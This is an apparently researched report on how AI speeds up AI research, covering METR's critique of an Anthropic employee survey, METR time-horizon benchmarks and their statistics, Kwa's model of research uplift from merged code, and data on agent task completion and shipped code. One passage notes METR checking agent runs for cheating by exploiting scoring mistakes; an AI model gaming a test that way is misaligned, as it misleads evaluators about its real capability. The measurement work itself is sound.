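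Five employees gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic messaged them directly to ask what they had meant, but did not follow up with the employees who had given the reassuring answer. It reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question. METR thought an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.

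METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers, for instance if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Even a perfect survey showing that Opus 4.6 could not do an entry-level researcher's whole job would therefore not be enough to show that the risk was low.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research, though the model had been public for months. The lack of such reports is fairly strong evidence because so many people outside Anthropic had used the model.

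In April, METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review, one of the risk report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would correct the miscount. In its published summary, METR says it expects the correction. The correction would not change the coarse answers, the wording or the small sample. Anthropic's April poll on Mythos Preview had eight times as many respondents, but it measured uplift, so it doesn't resolve METR's objections to the question about replacing a researcher.

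METR had also recommended that Anthropic publish other evidence about the pace of its research. Anthropic did so in September, though not necessarily because of that advice. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports the company's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the work. The disagreement about how well Anthropic describes its own acceleration continued in November, when METR judged that the company's August risk report had understated that acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

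An AI company's employees can have reasons to understate what its models can do as well as to exaggerate it, as in the February survey. High uplift is good publicity, but Anthropic would have had to write a more comprehensive risk report if it had become less confident that Opus 4.6 fell below the threshold. The 16 respondents may therefore have overstated their productivity and understated the model's ability to replace a colleague.

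### How to get better answers

METR mainly advises AI companies to ask about value, define it carefully, and put the question to managers or to researchers who study productivity. Managers see the finished work but don't feel the relief of having an agent write it, so they are less likely to mistake an easier week for a more productive one. Managers have biases too, especially if they approved the spending on AI.

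METR also wants larger samples inside the AI companies, and the same questions at each one so that the answers are comparable. For questions about dangerous abilities, it suggests letting respondents give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "less than 1%". It would shorten its own survey, because many participants complained of fatigue.

Surveying the same people again could show how their uplift has changed, even if they consistently overstate it. If a group always overstates its uplift by half, it will report 3x when the true figure is 2x, and 3.75x a year later when the true figure is 2.5x. Both reports are too high, but the 25% growth they show is correct. If the respondents were new each time, researchers couldn't tell such growth from a change in who answered. METR hopes to survey its participants again, which would also let it compare the 2.5x they expected for March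 2027 with what they report then.

A repeat survey would still measure only what people believe. METR's boldest suggestion is to ask people what payment they would accept to give up their AI tools for a month, and then take the tools away from some of them. Respondents would have a reason to answer honestly, and managers could see how much less those people got done without the tools.

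## Benchmarks of long tasks

A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks and judges success by a fixed rule, so its results don't depend on what people believe about their own productivity. The agent benchmark forecasters use most is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it keeps working, so Codex's 25-hour run doesn't mean that Codex had a 25-hour horizon.

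### How METR measures a time horizon

METR needs some tasks that weak models can do and others that strong models can't. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no existing test covered both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and the models of 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks. The first has 66 small steps that each take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. The second, HCAST, has longer jobs in programming, machine learning and computer security. The third, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

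METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.

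Each agent then attempts every task six times, within a limit on time and tokens. A program scores the attempts, and METR's staff check suspicious ones for cheating, such as exploiting a mistake in the scoring.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same number, 2^β. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

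horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. When GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, METR examined its results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore turn only some of its failures into successes.

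At the start of 2026, METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31. The other lengths are estimates, so the scale is least certain for the longest tasks.

### One model at several success rates

In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 63 minutes. The 50% horizon is about 13.8 times as long as the 80% horizon. At 80%, the term (1/p − 1) is 1/4, so (1/4)^(1/β) must equal 1/13.8, which makes 1/β about 1.89. At 90%, the term is 1/9, so the implied horizon is 14.5 hours × (1/9)^1.89, or about 14 minutes.

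| Chance of success | Length of task for a human |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 hours |
| 66% | 4 hours |
| 80% | 63 minutes |
| 86% | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 14 minutes |
| 99% | 9 seconds |

The last row is an extrapolation from the formula. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result. The other rows show how one person can call an agent reliable for about 30 minutes while another credits the same model with a 14-hour horizon. Grady and Huang's January estimate of 30 minutes is very close to the 80% horizons of the best models then available.

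Which row matters depends on what happens to the output. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a 50% success rate can be transformative for a developer who reviews everything and keeps only the successes, but would be a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers. This may be part of why developers praise the agents while companies remain cautious.

METR soon revised the Opus 4.6 figure. Its software had been adding a penalty term when it fitted the curve, and after METR removed the term on 3 March, the 50% horizon fell to about 12 hours. The 90% horizon becomes 15 minutes if the 80% horizon stayed at 63 minutes, or 20 minutes if it rose to 75. The correction hardly changes the contrast between the rows.

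The statistical uncertainty is much larger than the correction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the revised 50% horizon. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

### The trend and the ceiling

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The acceleration since 2024 looked stronger on the larger task suite.

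| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, 2026 tasks | Growth per year, 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

The first row uses the old estimates for the earliest models, which METR didn't test again. In the other rows, much of the difference comes from changing the tasks. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though neither model had changed. This widened the gap between them and made progress look faster. METR thinks the new suite is better but measures a slightly different trend.

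The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Its author expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, reasoning that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) and would soon run out of cheap ways to expand it further. There was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, when METR's updated trend had a doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

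METR ran short of tasks that the best agents couldn't do. To estimate an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of longer tasks that the agent mostly fails. Cotra reports that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. With so few failures, METR can't distinguish a 12-hour horizon from a 40-hour one. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, with a horizon of 16 hours or more, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

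METR responded on 20 November with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes far longer tasks, and Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish ones that take a person about a work week.

METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse on them. In one task, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These failures are more relevant to forecasting when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive than another doubling of the time horizon on software tasks would be.

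### Sequoia's dates, recalculated

Grady and Huang used METR's seven-month doubling time to project when agents would do tasks that take an expert a day, a year and a century. They did not specify a success rate, though the choice of rate affects the projected dates about as much as the choice of doubling time.

The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, shortly before the essay. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for an 80% success rate. The calculation uses an eight-hour working day and a 2,000-hour working year.

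| | A day | A year | A century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grady and Huang | 2028 | 2034 | 2037 |
| 50% success, doubling every 7 months | spring 2026 | late 2030 | late 2034 |
| 50% success, doubling every 4 months | early 2026 | late 2028 | early 2031 |
| 80% success, doubling every 7 months | spring 2028 | late 2032 | late 2036 |
| 80% success, doubling every 4 months | spring 2027 | late 2029 | early 2032 |

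Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% adds about 3.4 doublings, which delays every date by two years on the slow trend and by 14 months on the fast one. Grady and Huang's dates come closest to the slow trend at 80%. Starting at 30 minutes in late 2025 reproduces all three dates if a day counts as eight hours but a year counts as 8,760, which assumes an expert working around the clock, though they may have calculated the dates some other way.

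Agents soon passed the first milestone at a 50% success rate. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours the month after the essay appeared. By September, the slow seven-month trend would have put the leading model at about 13 hours and the fast trend at about 26, while GPT-6 Astra reached roughly 40. METR measured Astra on a different suite, so the comparison is loose, but the result is hard to fit to the slow trend. At an 80% success rate, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's horizon at four hours, one doubling short of a working day and well ahead of either trend.

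A more basic problem with the later milestones is that there may be hardly any tasks of that length. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project divides fairly well, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller ones. If that were completely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces.

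Cotra doubts it will fully work, because people on a long project rely on an understanding of the whole that never gets into the written plan. Dividing a six-month project clearly enough for workers who lack that understanding might take two months. Still, if she is even partly right, moving from year-long to century-long tasks is mostly a matter of money and coordination, and extending a straight line is a poor way to predict when it will happen. Her colleague Tom has suggested measuring how long a large *team* would take instead.

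### Whether anything jumped in November 2025

Users who came to believe over the winter that long-horizon agents had arrived dated the change to late November, when Opus 4.5 was released. Its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was the longest METR had published. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, slightly shorter than the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had released five days earlier. METR attributed the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons to its unusually good performance on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of its success rate against task length.

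Taken at face value, the two fitted curves cross at a task length of about 50 minutes. Codex-Max was more likely to succeed on shorter tasks, and Opus on longer ones. A programmer who gave agents long tasks could have noticed a real improvement that someone who gave them short tasks never saw. But the difference between the models is well within METR's margin of error, so this is only a possible explanation.

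Whether Opus 4.5 was ahead of the trend depends on which tasks METR used. On the original suite, the best horizon rose from GPT-5's 138 minutes in August to Opus 4.5's 289 minutes in November, a doubling time of about 3.4 months. On the 2026 suite, which is larger and better, the same two models scored 214 and 320 minutes. That is a doubling time of about six months, slower than the trend since 2024.

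Neither version can settle the matter. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* notes that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, though the models came out 15 months apart and Sonnet was obviously better. A test that can barely separate those two won't detect a change within one autumn. The apparent leap from about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in December to 12 for Opus 4.6 in February is uncertain for the same reason. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", and concludes that the acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artefact.

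Other benchmarks help because their errors are at least partly different. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures:

- METR's 50% horizon, on a logarithmic scale.
- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.
- An index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks.
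- An index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

Epoch's mathematics index combines benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It assumes that the chance of a model answering a question correctly depends on a × (θ − b), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. It fits all three at once.

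Epoch then tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch fitted each curve to only the early data and checked how well it predicted the next six months. It then added an observation and repeated the test.

The evidence for acceleration was strong for the first three measures on the list. Two separate straight lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models such as o1. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast. The change therefore dates to 2024, about a year before programmers noticed it. Epoch can't say which part of the change caused the acceleration, because companies also increased reinforcement learning and the computing power used for each answer in the same few months.

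WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and companies haven't focused on training models for these conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

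Several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two straight lines, so Epoch's study doesn't rule out a further speed-up in 2026. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 since late 2024. By the rule of thumb Naam uses, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so the horizon would double every 3.7 months at OpenAI's rate and every 4.3 months at Epoch's, which is a modest difference. Growth in Anthropic's own index has sped up more, to 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, but that figure depends on unreleased models.

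Even with perfect data, people could disagree about whether a given improvement was a jump. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal units, as a thermometer does. Opus 4.6 added about six hours to the best 50% horizon, as much as all earlier models combined. But that was only one doubling, whereas the models between GPT-4 and o1 had added more than three. Neither way of counting is wrong, but a user cares instead about whether the agent can now do a particular job.

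The benchmarks fit the threshold explanation of the winter's reports fairly well. Progress sped up in 2024 and continued at about that pace, to the point where delegating many programmers' tasks saved time. METR's wide intervals are also compatible with a sudden jump in November, but the data give no particular reason to infer one.

### From test scores to useful work

Automated tests usually check whether code runs correctly, but maintainers also care whether it is readable and follows their project's conventions. When METR studied this using SWE-bench's programming problems, maintainers rejected about half of the submissions that had passed the benchmark's tests, citing poor code quality and broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If that proportion held everywhere, an agent with an 80% pass rate would produce acceptable work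 about 40% of the time. That figure probably understates the agent's usefulness, since maintainers also send back many human first drafts, and an agent can often fix the problems a reviewer points out.

METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin lists differences from real work that METR itself acknowledges: the agent doesn't have to deal with anyone else, it rarely has to economise on a scarce resource, and few mistakes are irreversible. On the messiest half of the original tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. An agent that fails a tidy version of a job will probably fail the messy version as well, so a rising score does remove one obstacle, and Witkin goes too far when he concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His objection that the human times came from a small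 and unrepresentative group of people is stronger.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) tests how much those human times matter. METR ignores failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and counting those attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the human times by 2.3 shifts the trend line without changing its slope. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by about five months.

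The slope could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, and progress on the hardest tasks would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

The scores can also understate agents' abilities. METR picks a harness by trying options on a small set of tasks, then runs the whole suite with it. Moving the original tasks to a new testing system raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes, though most of the increase could be chance. People who build a harness around one project can get much more out of a model. Greenblatt did this, and estimated that horizons were 20 times longer on easily checked software. Cotra thinks that by March agents could already do some extremely well-specified jobs that would take a person over 100 hours, such as writing a compiler.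 METR also tests only some models, often weeks after their release.

An open-ended task has no maximum score, so METR has tried measuring agents in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, in which six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made more than 20 times faster. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced no gains that held up when checked, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 produced valid gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The longest horizon was $3,300, based on METR's very uncertain estimate that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain. These results are modest, but the newer models made progress on a problem where skilled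 people had already found the easy improvements.

Agents have shorter time horizons on real research tasks than on METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed on their own about 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Drawing METR's curve through the middle of those two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, whereas Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is a work week. Ramez Naam estimates the 80% horizon in real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates converted from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

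Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code. Someone who already knows it might need as little as a tenth of the time. If the full factor of ten applies, a factor of three or four remains, which messy work could easily explain.

If the gap is a constant factor of 30, it delays a forecast by only about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case no fixed delay corrects for it. OpenAI's figures partly support him. In March its agents completed 23% and 13% of tasks in the same two ranges. The same calculation gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for that month, and that horizon has since doubled roughly every five months. Over the same period, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

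Those 80% figures are extrapolations from much longer tasks, and the researchers may have given agents harder work by October. But Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern a year earlier, with more success on long tasks and no gain in the task length it could handle reliably. A researcher who checks every result benefits from more success on long tasks, while a company that wants to run research without people also needs agents that can handle longer tasks reliably.

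## Records of work done: code, tasks and revenue

AI companies keep records of real work, such as how much code their staff add to the shared codebase, which jobs agents finish and what customers pay. These records don't depend on programmers' estimates of their own speed, which can be wrong. But counts of lines or tasks don't measure how much the work was worth, and most of the disagreement about the records is about its value.

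### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged on average 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. The essay gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, so any of those years gives about the same multiple.

Most of the growth came in the winter of 2025–26, when programmers elsewhere also reported that agents had started to work. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimates that output was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's staff also got early access to Claude Mythos Preview that winter, which probably explains part of the rise.

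Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, so they had little reason to pad the count. It still calls the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

The share of code that AI writes is a less useful number, because once it is near 100% it can't rise much further, whether people are producing twice as much as before or twenty times as much. It also depends on which code is counted. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, but the company's leaders say 90% or more because they also count scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's earlier *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share at about 50% of merged lines and probably closer to 90% of all code that was of any use.

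### From code to research

In July 2026, Kwa asked what the eightfold figure implies about researcher uplift. An uplift of 2x here means that AI is as useful as having every researcher work twice as fast at everything. He started with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of research time that went to coding before AI. Kwa uses 50%, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. If code rises eightfold and the other work doesn't change, research output rises by 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

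The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that extra code can make up for a lack of other work to a particular, moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in Cobb-Douglas. A lower σ means that code is of little use without more thinking and experiments to go with it. A higher σ means that researchers can replace much of the other work with code. Nobody knows the right value for AI research, but Kwa found that it hardly affects the answer:

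| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If σ is 0.5, extra code soon stops being useful, so sensible researchers cut coding from half their time to about a sixth. To produce 8 times as much code in that time, they need AI to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive. The extra code adds little, but the researchers gain a lot of time for everything else. If σ is 2, they move most of their time into coding, so a 4.8x speedup explains the same amount of code. Each extra piece of code is worth more, but AI has helped less in producing it. The overall gain is therefore nearly the same in both cases.

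The cancellation is so close partly by luck. Kwa shows that, for σ near 1, σ has no effect on uplift when code has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If Anthropic's output reached 20 times the old level, the same three values of σ would give uplifts of 3.4x, 4.5x and 6.0x.

The assumption that coding took half of research time (β = 50%) matters much more. The basic formula gives 1.9x with β at 30% and 4.3x at 70%. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β. Anthropic could reduce that uncertainty by publishing how its researchers divided their time before and after they began using agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) urges companies to track this, among other metrics.

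### Wordy code and code for fun

The calculation so far treats a new line of code as worth as much as an old one. Kwa discusses several good reasons to doubt this.

AI probably speeds up writing low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Kwa models this by assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so a 27x speedup on low-stakes code implies 3x on high-stakes code. The estimated uplift then falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x, depending on how much of the earlier coding was low-stakes.

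AI also tends to write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed jobs both with and without AI, and wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it, with a wide interval of 1.22 to 2.57. The models were those of early 2025. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code. Together with the correction for low-stakes code, this reduces uplift to between 1.84x and 2.08x. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the growth in 2026, since AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5x, and newer models don't seem much wordier. He concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it get longer than it needs to be.

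Some of the additional code does something new but not very useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used agents to diagram every dependency between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. At Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. As with the scientist's website, the work was worth less than the time a person would have needed to do it.

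Coding with agents can be fun, and Kwa accepts that researchers may do more of it than is worth the time for their research. The correction for this is the hardest of his to measure, and he thinks it grows as agents get better.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree, including Nate Rush, who helped to lead the first trial. Rush agreed that 2x was plausible but thought Kwa relied too heavily on a single metric. He argued that if the new code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, Anthropic may have produced only about 2.5 times as much real code. He also worried more than Kwa about who counts as a contributor, because the average rises if people who rarely code are no longer counted. Rush's guesses are about as plausible as Kwa's, so we can't tell from the line count alone whether uplift is 1.6x or 2.5x.

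Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress in proportion, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa borrows an approximation from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of AI progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power fixed, an uplift of 2.83x makes overall progress 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates.

| Assumption | Comparable code | Researcher uplift | Overall progress |
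|---|---|---|---|
| New code as useful as old | 8x | 2.83x | 1.77x |
| Kwa's central estimate | | 2.5x | 1.7x |
| New code 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4x | 2.1x | 1.5x |
| Rush's guess | 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.3x |

Doubling the pace of progress would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5x. So even the top row is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling its pace. Greenblatt's own estimate of researcher uplift that spring was 1.6x, as Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

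These figures could also be too low, because they include no gains from AI outside coding. If AI made the rest of the work even 1.3 times as productive, the uplift in the top row would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x.

### Days too full for one person

Epoch AI tried to measure work in hours instead of lines of code. For each pull request that OpenAI had merged into Codex's public repository, it had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce the change without AI. It then took the middle estimate for each change and added up the hours per day for each of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, these totals exceeded 24 hours on 8% of the days when these people contributed, up from 2% a year earlier.

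The 2% is a poor baseline, because the repository had just opened and the figure represents two days out of 101. The share was 1% or less in the second half of 2025, then jumped to 5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 8% in the second. The sharp change came in the winter, as it did in Anthropic's merged code. Steady improvement past the point where delegating becomes worthwhile could explain it, as it could the programmers' reports.

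Measuring the share above a high cut-off also exaggerates change. The share of days with at least 12 hours of work rose by a smaller multiple, from about 7% in late 2025 to 25%, and three-quarters of days still had less. These people build one of the leading coding agents, so their typical day is at least as interesting as their most extreme ones.

Epoch treats its estimated hours as only an upper bound on the time AI saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something simpler. The estimates are also rough. On the median pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch had no human timings to check them against. If the models consistently overestimated the hours, the trend would still hold. The trend would be misleading if AI-written code had come to look like more work than it is, though Epoch did instruct the models to judge difficulty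 and not just size.

### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone

A finished task is closer to useful research than a merged line. But the 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI estimated its agents completed unaided in October is an average, and it hides a wide spread between kinds of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI* adds the second and fourth rows of this table to the figures in OpenAI's own summary:

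| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

With a spread like this, the average depends heavily on what researchers delegate. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were code for running models, agents would complete 52%. If monitoring grew to three-quarters, they would complete 66% without having improved. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain part of the rise from 23% in March (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). But OpenAI also reported in September that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks, and this harder work would hide some of the agents' progress.

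Whether a person helped also matters. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. The report also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated research intern, able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents were completing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. The announcement and the 35% figure are compatible because the intern works under human direction, but a forecaster who heard only the announcement would probably imagine a more independent system.

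Anthropic reports a much higher success rate on a similar measure. Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. The two companies define tasks and success differently, and an AI system judged the results in both cases, so the rise at each company is more informative than the gap between them.

OpenAI's records show that researchers have been posting fewer requests in a main internal channel for technical help. Attendance has also fallen at the office hours where teams helped with experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. These records weren't designed to measure AI. People seem to be getting at least some of their answers from agents, which fits the high score for technical questions.

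The most important work for the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher is choosing what to try, and agents' record on this is much less impressive. High-level planning was a very small fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August. According to Infobae, the company's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said Codex had supplied key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all their ideas.

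Anthropic tested models' judgement on records of its own researchers' sessions. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But the human had chosen badly at all of these moments. At 127 others, where the human's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model with these results could be very useful for catching mistakes and still be a bad choice to run the project.

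### Code that never ships

Outside the AI companies, much of the new code seems not to reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with logs of their AI use. They estimated that autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But the 180% gain in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to the summary in *Beyond Code Generation* (2026). On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total use. Total use is a demanding measure because people have limited time for apps, but the drop from 180% more commits to 30% more releases occurs before any customer is involved.

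They attribute it to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Kwa's σ is slightly different, since it concerns code and other research work. Putting 0.25 into his model gives the strange result that Anthropic's researchers would need to code about 270 times as fast as before and spend only 1.5% of their time on it. Either bottlenecks constrain research at an AI company less than they constrain ordinary software work, or much of the code in the eightfold increase isn't comparable to the old code. The second possibility would support Rush.

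CircleCI (2026), which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, found the same bottleneck in its own data. In February it reported that the median team's activity had risen 15% on feature branches, where unfinished work sits, and fallen 7% on the main branch, which teams release from. By the second quarter, main-branch activity was flat year over year, and CircleCI reported that 76.7% of main-branch runs succeeded, up from 70.8%. The company sells a remedy for slow delivery, so it has a reason to look for the problem. Its claim that the top 5% of teams have solved it is also doubtful. Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery but does the CircleCI 2026 Report really show* that those teams' pipelines take 6 seconds on average, which leaves very little time to test anything.

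Code quality can also fall as output rises. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) followed software projects after they adopted agents. Projects new to AI tools made 36% more commits and added 77% more lines, so the average commit added about 30% more lines. Projects that already used AI in their code editors got little extra output. Code complexity rose by more than a third in both groups, which will make later changes harder for people and perhaps for agents.

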